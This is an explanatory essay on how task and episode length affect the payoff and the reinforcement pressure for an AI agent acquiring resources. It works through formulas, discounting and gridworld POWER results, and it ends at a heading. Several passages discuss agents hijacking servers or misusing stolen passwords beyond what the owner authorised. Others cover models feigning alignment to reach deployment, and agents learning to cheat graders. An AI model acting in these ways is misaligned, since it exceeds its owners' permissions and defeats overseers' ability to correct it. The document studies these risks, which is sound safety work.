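# How the length of a task changes what an AI agent gains by acquiring resources

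## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages, placing orders or searching files. Most current agents run on a large language model, and developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. Researchers in AI safety have long expected capable agents to gather money, computing power, access and influence, even when nobody asked them to, because these resources help with nearly any task. How much the resources help depends on how much time the agent has left to use them.

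Suppose two AI agents are each offered a loan of computing power that takes five minutes to set up. One has ten minutes to solve an equation, and the other has a year to run a shop. The first would give up half its time for capacity it may not need, since a correct solution earns full marks and more computing power can't raise the score further. The second would lose only five minutes and could use the extra capacity for the rest of the year to forecast demand, compare suppliers and answer customers. Even if the agents were copies of the same model with the same inclinations, the loan would be worth accepting only for the one running the shop.

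### How training rewards an action

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes next and is divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task, from start to reset. On a maths problem, the model may only write out its reasoning and an answer, while an agent with a computer may issue hundreds of commands and read each result. A grader then assigns a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. Then the environment resets, and the next attempt starts without the money, files or machines that the last one gathered. An asset still unused at the reset adds nothing to the score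 unless the score counts it, as when the task is to run a shop and the score includes its closing bank balance.

Often the reward is an outcome reward, which depends on the result of the episode and on no judgement of the separate steps. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, describe a form that developers use widely for reasoning models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A rule-based program checks the response, for instance by testing whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent or by running code against a set of tests. In simplified form, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

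J(θ) = E[ f(y, y*) ],

where y is the model's response, y* the correct answer, f the checker's score, and E the average over problems and responses. Nothing that happened on the way to y enters the formula except through y. If f can only return pass or fail, the reward is also capped: further resources add nothing once the answer is right. A shop's profit has no such ceiling.

When an agent receives a single score after several hundred actions, it is hard to work out which actions earned it. This is the credit assignment problem. Simple algorithms give every action in the episode the same credit, so a successful run reinforces its detours along with its good moves. Partly for this reason, the payoff of an acquisition differs from the reinforcement pressure towards it. The payoff is how much the acquisition raises the reward. Reinforcement pressure is how strongly training raises the probability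 of the behaviour. It depends on both the payoff and how often the agent tries the behaviour. If no agent takes out the loan during training, training cannot strengthen borrowing, however profitable the loan would have been.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether models might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later. It describes a further looseness called slack, which is the room a training process leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Carlsmith compares low-slack training to a financial firm that sacks anyone who falls behind on profits, and says he is unsure how much slack training will have.

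### Why resources help with so many goals

Instrumental resource acquisition means getting money, computing power, access, information or influence because it helps achieve some other goal. The claim that very different agents will do this is part of a broader thesis called instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats a definition published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 as a leading statement of that thesis. Bostrom held that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives the extreme example of an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. Such an agent would have reason to acquire physical resources without limit, since more machines yield more digits.

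An agent that must produce a thousand digits in the next minute has no use for a data centre that takes three years to build. Bostrom made his claim for a wide range of situations but not all, and in a short episode many resources do not raise the chance of success.

Thorstad objects to the second half of the definition because an agent will not necessarily pursue a resource that would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. The same distinction applies in the formal literature. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose 2021 theorems Thorstad examines, use a measure called POWER, which is how well an agent in a given state could do, averaged over many possible goals. A state with high POWER is useful, but concluding that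 the agent will head for it requires further assumptions about the agent. The length of an episode directly affects how useful a resource is, but it affects behaviour only through what training reinforces or what the agent plans for itself.

### Five lengths of a task

People call a task "long" in at least five senses. The right-hand column gives invented figures for an agent that runs a simulated shop.

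| Length | What it measures | The simulated shop |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | How long a skilled person would need for the same work | Six weeks |
| Running time | How long the agent runs by the clock on the wall | Eight hours |
| Steps | How many actions the agent takes | 3,000 |
| Simulated time | How much time passes inside the environment | One year |
| Rewarded horizon | The longest delay between an action and a consequence that can still change the reward credited to that action | One simulated year if the score is the closing balance; one simulated day if each day's takings count only towards that day's actions |

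The most widely quoted figures are the "time horizons" published by the research organisation METR, which are based on human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those times, and finds the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. For GPT-5, this was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of the work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR (2026) states that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, "not the length of time AIs can work independently". It also does not give the length of the episodes on which a developer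 trained the model.

Repeated work shows how much these lengths can differ. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. But suppose a developer put all thousand into one episode and gave a single reward at the end, based on the number solved. A faster computer obtained during the third problem would then help with the remaining 997. The task would still be short by METR's measure, but the agent would have good reason to get the computer early.

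The claim about resource acquisition concerns the rewarded horizon, an idea that comes from Carlsmith, who distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An "intuitive episode" is any natural unit that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. An "incentivized episode" is the span over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, that span could be much shorter than six months but no longer, because consequences after 1 July could not have influenced any update to the weights.

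Some algorithms effectively shorten the horizon by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action counts for about 37% of its value; with γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003%. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, and only the end of the episode limits which rewards count. Even over a long horizon, a resource helps only if the agent has opportunities to use it. An agent that plays through a simulated year in eight hours still has a year's sales from which to earn back a loan, but it has very little opportunity to do so if the year contains only three decisions. The break-even horizon, the episode length above which the gain from acquiring a resource exceeds the loss from spending time on it, therefore differs from task to task.

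An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks, and this need not match the rewarded horizon. Carlsmith imagines a model that developers train to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It could leave training with the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, either because that goal earns just as much within the ten minutes or because training has enough slack for the goal to survive even if it earns less. In a harder case he raises, overseers who want long-term profit reward actions immediately when they look likely to produce it. A model that plans for the long term may then score best, even though no long-term consequence affects the training updates. A short rewarded horizon therefore removes one reason for an agent to acquire resources but does not guarantee that the agent will plan only for the short term.

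### Hubinger's argument about long-horizon training

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, links resource acquisition to the horizon of training. He revisits three routes to misaligned models that he had set out at the start of 2024, each with his probability that it would prove catastrophic. He had given 5–10% to pretraining producing a misaligned model on its own, 10–15% to reinforcement learning accidentally selecting a misaligned character from among those a pretrained model can imitate, and 20–25% to large amounts of outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long horizons. He writes that what matters is whether training environments are "long-horizon enough that they incentivize convergent instrumental subgoals" such as resource acquisition and power-seeking.

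He argues that an AI able to do a chief executive's job would be worth a great deal of money, so developers will want to train models on similar work, which rewards gathering resources and power. Enough of this training would produce a coherent agent with long-term goals. He thinks most such agents would pretend to share their developers' aims so that their own goals survived until deployment, and outcome-based training would then exert no pressure to correct them. His probabilities are personal judgements, not calculations. Only the first part of the argument concerns resources, and a model could learn to borrow early and invest well in a shop without acquiring any lasting goal beyond the shop.

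When he wrote the post, Hubinger considered this route the most worrying of the three and the one the field had barely encountered, because developers did little training on the long-term pursuit of real-world goals. He thought they were clearly moving toward such training. He thought Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business, was the kind of task that would select for acquiring resources if anyone trained on it. People disagree about how long training episodes will become.

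A critic replying under the post accepted that training on long tasks would make agents more single-minded, but doubted that the effect would be strong enough. The critic argued that pretraining gives a model a strong leaning towards decent human behaviour, and that reinforcement learning selects only a little against it. Hubinger answered that this leaning does not help if the objective directly rewards power-seeking and resource acquisition, because any model with a high reward will then have had to do those things. His answer is hard to fault as a point about payoff. But the critic's doubt is mostly about reinforcement pressure, meaning how far training moves a model from where it began, and a large payoff does not show that training moves it far.

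Pretraining itself gives no comparable incentive. Hubinger has lowered his estimate for that route to 1–5%, because he thinks training purely on prediction yields "a predictor, not an agent". The text before each token is fixed data, and training scores the model only on the probability it gave to the token that came next, not on anything its prediction might bring about later. If a passage describes a trader who borrows money, predicting the word "borrowed" improves the score on that word. It does not make the next hundred words easier to predict, and even if it did, the update would not credit the earlier prediction. The rewarded horizon is in effect a single token. A pretrained model can still write like someone who wants power, but it does so by imitating people in its training text.

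Reinforcement learning lacks this limit because it credits an action for its effect on later rewards. The limit depends on how training assigns credit, not on the kind of task. One commenter on Hubinger's post considered a model that reasons at length before each prediction, with training that rewards the whole chain of reasoning for the accuracy of the prediction. Early steps would then earn credit for what they made possible later, and the commenter expected the model to develop the abilities of an agent, even though its task was still to predict text.

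### Permitted and unauthorised acquisition

An AI agent running a shop acquires resources when it reinvests its profits in stock, and also when it finds a supplier's password and orders goods on the supplier's account. The owner expects the reinvestment as part of the job, but using the password goes beyond anything the owner authorized. The payoff argument covers both cases because it depends only on what it takes to get a resource, how much the resource helps and how long the agent can use it before the episode ends. An hour on a hijacked server speeds up a calculation as much as an hour on a rented one, and may cost less. Authorization affects the reward only if the grader can detect a breach and penalizes it.

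How far an agent goes to acquire resources also depends on what else it cares about. Thorstad remarks that he very much hopes to receive his monthly pay, but that far fewer people pursue wealth at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks control over humanity. Anyone arguing that agents will acquire resources therefore has to specify which resources, how much and by what means.

Hubinger's reply to his critic is strongest for permitted acquisition. A shop agent that never buys stock cannot earn a high profit, so any high-scoring shop agent must have learned to buy some. An agent will learn to steal only if permitted means leave some reward out of reach, the agent tries forbidden means during training, and the grader fails to detect or penalize them. A longer rewarded horizon raises the value of both stolen and purchased resources. But if agents with longer tasks save and invest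 more, that alone is not evidence that they will steal.

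## A worked example: when acquiring resources pays back within an episode

Suppose an agent has T hours to process a backlog of customer orders. Training scores it once, at the end, on the amount of work it completed, where one unit is the work it can do in an hour with its original equipment. The rewarded horizon is therefore the whole episode. At the start, the agent can set up a faster server. This takes c hours, during which it processes no orders, and afterwards it works faster by a fraction g. The figures in this example are illustrative.

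Without the server, the agent's output is T. With it, the agent works for T − c hours at a speed of 1 + g, so setting it up pays if

(1 + g)(T − c) > T, which is the same as T > c(1 + 1/g).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even horizon. Suppose the server takes half an hour to set up and makes the agent 50% faster, so c = 0.5 and g = 0.5. Each hour of work after the setup makes up half an hour of lost time, so the agent breaks even after one hour of work, and the break-even horizon is 1.5 hours. In a one-hour episode, the server would cut the agent's output by a quarter. It would raise output by 12.5% in a two-hour episode, by 41% in an eight-hour one and by just under 50% in a week (168 hours). The gain can never exceed the 50% increase in speed, so most of the effect of a longer episode comes within the first few hours.

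Whether a resource is worth acquiring depends on how long the episode is relative to what it takes to acquire the resource. In *DeliveryGym* (2026), a training environment in which agents make simulated deliveries, resources matter within 60 turns. An agent covers at most 80 metres a turn, so a 3.5-kilometre route takes at least 44 turns, and it uses more energy than the agent starts with. An agent that runs out of energy loses 900 seconds and $5 to a hospital visit. Stopping to rest or recharge can therefore be worthwhile even in what most people would call a short episode.

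### A longer episode changes which resource is best

Suppose the agent could instead apply for a cluster of machines. Applying and setting up the cluster would take 20 hours, but the agent would then work four times as fast (c = 20, g = 3). The break-even horizon is just under 27 hours.

| Episode length | Change in output with the server | Change in output with the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | −25% | −100% (never ready) |
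| 8 hours | +41% | −100% (never ready) |
| 24 hours | +47% | −33% |
| 32 hours | +48% | +50% |
| 168 hours | +50% | +252% |

The cluster becomes a better choice than the server when the episode is longer than about 32 hours. In a shorter episode, choosing the cluster would be a mistake, even though it is far more powerful. A longer episode therefore increases the value of resources that were already worth having, and also makes resources that take more to acquire worth acquiring.

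The agent might also get both the server and the cluster. If the server speeds up the work of getting the cluster, the application takes 13.3 hours instead of 20. If the two speedups also multiply, the agent ends up six times as fast. Under these assumptions, getting both beats getting the server alone in any episode longer than about 18 hours.

A similar trade-off appears in formal work on instrumental convergence. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which an agent wants certain regions of a simplified universe to reach certain states. Highly capable agents in this model nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to make up for what extraction uses. That condition fails in an episode shorter than the break-even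 horizon. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that such theorems assume a good deal about the agent's goals and situation, including exact rules for how resources generate more resources, and concludes that they lend only limited support to a claim about agents in general. The break-even formula has the same weakness, since it assumes that output is simply speed multiplied by time.

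### Resources that produce more resources

The server gives its benefit once, but money can buy equipment that earns more money. Suppose the agent's capacity grows at a rate r while it puts all its effort into growth, and that it processes no orders in the meantime. After s hours of investment its capacity is e^(rs) times what it was, and it has T − s hours left in which to use it:

output = (T − s) × e^(rs).

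A unit of effort spent on orders yields one unit of output. The same effort spent on growth adds r units of capacity, each of which then works for the rest of the episode. Growth is better while r times the remaining time is greater than 1, so the agent should invest until T − 1/r and then only process orders. If the episode is shorter than 1/r, the agent should never invest.

With r = 0.1 per hour, the agent should spend the last ten hours on orders. In a 24-hour episode, it invests for the first 14 hours, multiplies its capacity by 4.1 and completes 40.6 units of work, about 1.7 times the 24 units it would complete without investing.

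Biologists apply the same rule to annual plants, which have one growing season to divide between leaves and seeds. Johansson and Bolmgren (2019), in *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?*, use a model in which a plant does best to flower when its growth rate, summed over the rest of the season, equals 1. At a constant growth rate r, that leaves a time of 1/r for making seeds. *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes*, a review, notes that plants in good light should flower later than plants in the dark. Similarly, the agent should invest for longer when growth is faster. At r = 0.2, it should turn to orders only for the last five hours.

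Equipment that wears out shortens the investment phase. The lecture notes *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* work through the case of a wasp colony that produces workers first and then queens and males, while its workers die at a rate μ. In the notation used here, the colony should switch at

T + (1/μ) × ln(1 − μ/r).

If the agent's machines fail at a rate of 5% per hour (μ = 0.05), the agent should spend the last 13.9 hours on orders instead of the last ten. Investment is then pointless in any episode shorter than 13.9 hours.

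For a week-long episode, the formula without wear gives an absurd answer. The agent would invest for 158 hours and finish with about 430,000 times the output of an agent that never invested. Long before then, it would run out of machines to buy or orders to process. If its capacity can't grow beyond ten times the starting level, the week's output is 8.6 times the baseline. If each hour of investment adds a fixed tenth of the starting capacity, however much the agent already has, the output is 4.7 times the baseline. In all three versions, investing raises output only if the episode is longer than ten hours, but the size of the gain in a long episode varies enormously. Predicting an agent's gain over a week or a year therefore requires knowing where returns diminish.

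Diminishing returns can also change the shape of the best plan. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* explains that a single abrupt switch from growth to reproduction is always best in models where the two trade off linearly. *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival* reports that plants do better to shift gradually when each additional unit of reproductive effort yields less. An agent running a shop might also face diminishing returns if customers will buy only a limited amount each day. It should then start selling early and keep reinvesting part of the proceeds.

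The rule also assumes that the agent knows when the episode will end, which isn't always true. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), some episodes have a fixed number of steps, some end when the agent signals completion, and others continue until the agent has spent a budget of tokens, calls to outside software or time. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* finds that when the length of the season is moderately uncertain, an insect colony does best to switch earlier. Above a certain level of uncertainty, the colony should produce workers and reproductive insects side by side for a while, so that it still has some offspring if the season ends early. An agent that can't tell when its episode will end has a similar reason to produce some results early.

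Training can teach an agent to gather information, which is also a resource, before it commits to a plan. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has to inspect items and spend one shared budget over several periods. In one example, the untrained model recognised that an item would become valuable late in the task but started spending before it finished inspecting, and it ran out of budget before the item's value peaked. The trained model finished inspecting and then worked out a single plan for the whole task. The paper presents this as a single case, so it shows that reinforcement learning can produce such a plan but not how often.

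### Discounted rewards

If training discounts later rewards, an agent may have reason to ignore an investment even in an endless episode. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If it first spends c steps on a permanent gain, its rewards start c steps later and are larger by a fraction g, which makes the total γ^c(1 + g)/(1 − γ). The acquisition pays if

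γ^c(1 + g) > 1.

At γ = 0.99, a 50% gain is worth at most 40 steps of effort, and quadrupled speed is worth at most 137. At γ = 0.9, the limits fall to 3 and 13 steps.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a study of agents that adjust the settings of a search algorithm, calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective planning horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Despite the name, it is a rewarded horizon, and it can serve as a rough substitute for T. In an undiscounted episode of 100 steps, a 50% gain would be worth up to 33 steps of effort, close to the discounted figure of 40. The study found that performance dropped as episodes grew longer than this horizon and conjectured that a higher discount factor would help.

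As γ approaches 1, γ^c also approaches 1, so in an endless episode any permanent gain outweighs the c steps spent acquiring it, however large c is, once γ is close enough to 1. Alexander Turner and colleagues made a stronger conjecture, quoted by Thorstad, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. The formula supports the part about accumulation but doesn't address harm, which would depend on whether the resources are scarce and whether others need them. The formula also doesn't apply to short episodes, and even at γ = 1, an agent with one hour loses by setting up the server.

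### Caps, resets and the risk of losing everything

If the reward is capped, the server helps only on tasks of medium difficulty. Suppose the agent passes if it clears the whole backlog and fails otherwise. In eight hours it can clear up to 8 hours' worth of orders without the server, or 11.25 hours' worth with it. The server therefore changes the result only when the backlog is more than 8 but no more than 11.25 hours' worth. The agent would clear a smaller backlog anyway and would fail to clear a larger one even with the server.

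Extending a capped task can even remove the incentive to acquire the server. With a backlog of 10 hours' work, the server turns a fail into a pass only if the time limit is between about 7.2 and 10 hours. With a 12-hour limit, the agent passes without it. An agent that is prone to mistakes or unsure how big the backlog is might still want the spare capacity as insurance, but this also becomes less useful as the limit gets longer.

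If the server disappears at the reset, setting it up is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's total score for that episode. Suppose instead that the server survived the reset and each episode lasted an hour. The agent would score 0.75 in the episode in which it set up the server and 1.5 in the next, for a total of 2.25, against 2 for an agent that never set one up. But an algorithm that scores each episode separately would penalise the setup for the low first score and credit the high second score to what the agent did in the second episode. Training would therefore discourage the setup, even though it raises the total. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, warns that researchers often confuse an episode with a session, and that "long-term" memory sometimes means memory that outlasts an episode and sometimes memory that outlasts a session. An agent's files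 can last for months even if training never rewarded it for anything beyond the next hour.

The risk of losing the resource, or of someone shutting the agent down for having it, works against longer episodes. Suppose that in every hour with the server, the agent runs a 1% risk of losing everything, including credit for the work it has already done. Its expected output is then

(1 + g)(T − c) × 0.99^(T − c).

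The expected gain peaks at about 30% in a seven-hour episode, falls to 16% at 24 hours and turns negative at about 40 hours. Over a week, the server would cut expected output by 72%. If the agent kept credit for finished work and lost only its remaining time, the server would be worthwhile up to about 86 hours. Stolen access is more likely to carry such a risk than a server the agent's owner has approved. In a long episode, even a small hourly chance of such a loss can make theft reduce expected output.

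### From payoff to reinforcement pressure

So far the calculations have concerned what the agent would gain. To find out how strongly training pushes it towards the server, suppose that it sets up the server in a fraction q of its attempts. Training changes q through a logit z, a number that can take any value and that determines the probability by q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the average score is R₁ with the server and R₀ without it, the overall average is qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀. Its slope with respect to z, which determines how far a simple training algorithm moves z, is

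q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀).

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the AI safety research group Geodesic, derives the formula for any number of actions. The update to an action's logit is the action's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. With two actions, the advantage of setting up the server is (1 − q)(R₁ − R₀), which gives the same formula.

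In an eight-hour episode, setting up the server raises the reward by 0.41, where the reward is measured as a multiple of the output without the server. The slope is about 0.1 if the agent sets up the server half the time, 0.004 if it does so once in a hundred attempts, and zero if it never does.

When q is small, the number of updates needed for the behaviour to take over is roughly proportional to 1/q and to 1/(R₁ − R₀). An acquisition takes about ten times as long to establish itself if the agent tries it a tenth as often, or if the gain from it is a tenth as large. Extending the episode from two hours to eight makes the gain from the server 3.25 times as large, but being 3.25 times less likely to try it cancels this out. Elaborate acquisitions are probably rarer to begin with. If getting the cluster takes five separate steps, and the agent has a 10% chance of taking each one, it will succeed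 on average once in 100,000 attempts.

Real training samples only a limited number of attempts at each update. If the agent makes eight attempts at a task and has a 0.1% chance of setting up the server in each, more than 99% of such groups of eight will contain no example for training to reinforce.

Starting probabilities can matter a lot even when the agent tries every option. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two runs of a simple training algorithm with three actions. In both, the agent starts by choosing the worst action 94% of the time. When the best action starts at 5% and the second best at 1%, the algorithm comes close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When those two probabilities are swapped, it drifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. An agent that often improves its ordinary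 work and rarely thinks of getting a server could keep doing ordinary work without one for a similar reason.

Geodesic found the same pattern in a model of cheating. Honest work earned an average reward of 0.8, and cheating earned 1. When cheating was rare enough at the start, the simulated agent learned honest work first, then switched to cheating after enough further training. A low starting probability therefore delays a higher-reward behaviour but does not rule it out. Geodesic cautions that such models do not prove that large language models will show the same effects.

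Training can also make acquisition more common when it has no benefit. Suppose the agent passes equally often with and without the server, and its remaining attempts fail for an unrelated reason. Training then reinforces both ways of passing and makes failure rarer. Geodesic proves that, in the continuous version of its model, if two actions are equally good, the one that starts out more common becomes increasingly common relative to the other. A model that picked up a habit of gathering tools in pretraining could therefore gather them even more often after training on short, capped tasks in which the extra tools neither help nor hurt.

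### Longer episodes leave time for fewer attempts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 agent-hours for training, which is enough for 333 three-hour episodes or about six week-long ones. If the agent sets up the server in 1% of episodes, it will do so about three times on average in the three-hour episodes, but most likely never in the week-long ones.

If the score is again a multiple of the output without the server, the reward difference is g − (1 + g)c/T. Dividing it by T gives the payoff per training hour, which has to be multiplied by q(1 − q) to give the reinforcement pressure. The payoff per hour is highest when

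T = 2c(1 + 1/g),

which is twice the break-even horizon, or three hours for the server.

| Episode length | Episodes in 1,000 hours | Gain from the server | Gain divided by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 667 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 hours | 333 | 25% | 8.3 points |
| 8 hours | 125 | 41% | 5.1 points |
| 24 hours | 42 | 47% | 2.0 points |
| 168 hours | 6 | 50% | 0.3 points |

The server is worth twice as much to the agent in week-long episodes as in three-hour ones. But at the same value of q, training on week-long episodes puts only about a twenty-eighth as much pressure per hour on the agent to acquire it. For the cluster, the pressure per hour is highest when episodes last about 53 hours. Lengthening episodes therefore shifts the pressure towards larger acquisitions as well as reducing the number of attempts.

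The peak depends on how the developer scores the work. If the score is the raw number of orders, a week's work counts for far more than three hours' work, and the pressure per training hour keeps rising with episode length, though more and more slowly. Unlimited compounding also removes the peak, because the gain then grows faster than the number of episodes falls. The calculation leaves out the noise from credit assignment, which, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), follows no universal rule based on the horizon alone.

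Some developers already change episode length during training. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents that search for evidence, starts with a small limit on the number of tool-using turns and raises it as the agent improves. When the agent had 75 turns from the beginning, the extra turns mostly prolonged failed attempts. A schedule like this could make the agent more or less likely to acquire resources. If the early episodes are below the break-even horizon, the agent enters the long episodes less inclined to set up the server. If they are slightly above it, the agent gets many short episodes in which to learn the habit before the long ones make it more valuable. The factor q(1 − q) slows unlearning as well as learning, so short episodes will not quickly remove a habit that is already rare.

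### When a rare pattern takes over

The formula treats R₁ and R₀ as fixed, but an agent gets better at whatever it practises. *Physics of RL*, a post about why reinforcement learning might produce models that reason about how to get reward, includes this effect in a small mathematical model. It divides attempts into those that involve such reasoning, which are very rare at first, and those that do not. The average reward is a mixture of the two, as in the server example. The agent's skill at each approach improves in proportion to how often it uses that approach. According to a footnote, much of the discussion could apply equally well to other patterns that help on enough of the training tasks, such as instrumental power-seeking.

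With only one training environment, the rare pattern can win if it earns more from the start and ordinary skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts out no better but improves fast enough to overtake. Under the model's assumptions, both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, as in a pass-or-fail task, so practice at ordinary work can close the gap and remove the pressure. In the uncapped order-processing task, the server would raise output by the same percentage even if the agent doubled its skill at handling orders, so the reason to acquire it would remain however good the agent became at ordinary work.

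The model also covers training on many environments at once, where becoming more likely to use a pattern in one environment makes the agent more likely to use it in others. If reward-seeking gets more reward than ordinary skills and carries over well between tasks, while ordinary skills hardly carry over, training on enough different environments makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very unlikely. The less likely it is at first, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. A developer could therefore strengthen a habit of acquiring resources without lengthening any episode, by training on a wider range of tasks that are already long enough to reward it.

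*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the strict division of attempts into two types, and calls for experiments that measure the relevant quantities in language models. One commenter wanted the model to include a penalty, and argued that a pattern which merely benefits from ordinary skill might never be worth learning. The setup time c is a penalty of this kind, and how much it matters depends on the length of the episode. On a thousand different one-hour tasks, setting up the server would lower the agent's score every time. The variety of tasks would then help training remove the habit, although it can also help spread a habit that raises the score.

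## Gridworlds: how the planning horizon changes what is worth holding

The server in the worked example was worth having because it helped process orders. Some researchers have asked what is worth holding before the agent's goal is known, and how the answer depends on the discount factor. They use environments small enough to solve exactly, such as gridworlds, which are maps of cells that an agent crosses one step at a time.

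A gridworld is one kind of Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for which state comes next, based only on the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. An optimal policy yields at least as much discounted reward as any other.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alexander Turner's plain-language post about his research, uses a map with five states. The agent can take candy at the start and keep it forever, or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug, either of which also lasts forever. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the candy with the wait itself. An agent with a long horizon mostly compares the candy with the better of chocolate and the hug.

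### Measuring what a state is worth

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined POWER by averaging over many reward functions. In the version they published in 2021, the formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution, V* is the largest total discounted reward an agent can earn under R from state s onwards, and E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

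Suppose the reward of each state on the candy map is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing candy gives a reward of C at every step. Waiting gives W once and then M forever, where M is the larger of the rewards for chocolate and the hug, so the discounted average reward from waiting is (1 − γ)W + γM. POWER at the start is the expected value of the larger of C and this average, which is 2/3 + γ²/12.

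| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| POWER at the start | 0.668 | 0.748 |
| POWER after waiting | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| POWER after taking candy | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Share of reward functions for which waiting is best | 51.7% | 66.5% |

Waiting leaves the agent with more POWER than candy does at both discount factors, because the agent still has a choice of treats. With γ near 0, waiting is best for half of the reward functions. That share rises to two thirds with γ near 1, because waiting gives access to two of the three permanent treats.

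An agent with one particular reward function has a threshold discount factor γ instead. If the reward is 0.7 for candy, 0.2 for the wait and 0.9 for the better of the other treats, waiting is better once γ exceeds about 0.71. This is the discounted break-even rule again, applied to one low-reward step. If candy has a higher reward than anything else on the map, waiting is not better at any discount factor.

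A longer horizon can also lower a state's POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state that it must leave at once. POWER there is 2/3 when γ is near 0 and 7/12 when γ is near 1. When only the next step matters, the agent gets the better of two rewards. Over a long run, it can collect the neighbour's reward at most every other step, so access to the neighbour is worth less.

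### Moves that gain short-term or long-term POWER

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), uses another small map to show that the discount factor can reverse which of two moves gains more POWER. The agent can go up, go down or stay. Going down gains the most POWER when γ is near 0. When γ is near 1, going up gains more than going down, and staying gains at least as much as either.

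The state below gives the agent more control over its next step, while the state above gives it more control over where it ends up. An agent that stays can still reach all six possible endings. Turner's post compares these two kinds of control to a deal between two flatmates in which one picks today's ice cream shop and the other decides where they will live next year.

A simplified map with invented numbers shows how large the reversal can be. Going down leads to a hall with three rooms, which all open onto the same exit. Going up leads to a hall with one room, which opens onto four exits. The agent stays forever at whichever exit it reaches. With uniform rewards as before, POWER is 3/4 − γ/4 in the lower hall and 1/2 + 3γ/10 in the upper hall. At γ = 0.1, the lower hall has more POWER (0.725 against 0.53), and at γ = 0.99, the upper hall does (0.80 against 0.50). The two are equal when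 γ is about 0.45. The choice between a server and a cluster had the same structure.

The thesis also proves that at γ = 1, if the agent can stay put, doing so gains at least as much POWER as any other move. So no action can be expected to increase POWER at γ = 1. This seems strange for something agents supposedly seek, but POWER at γ = 1 already counts everything the agent could eventually reach. For example, an agent with no money but a certain route to a fortune already has as much POWER as it will have once it is rich.

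Turner and colleagues prove a related bound for other discount factors. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.1 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Over a long horizon, then, it matters little whether the agent already holds something it could easily pick up later, such as a machine that anyone can rent at any hour. Keeping something it could never get back, such as an account that closes permanently when the agent logs out, matters much more.

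An agent with a long horizon still has reason to rent the machine, because it earns reward by using things. It must also eventually give up some options. On the thesis map, an agent that never moved would keep all six endings available but reach none of them, which would be optimal for few reward functions.

### Harris's mazes

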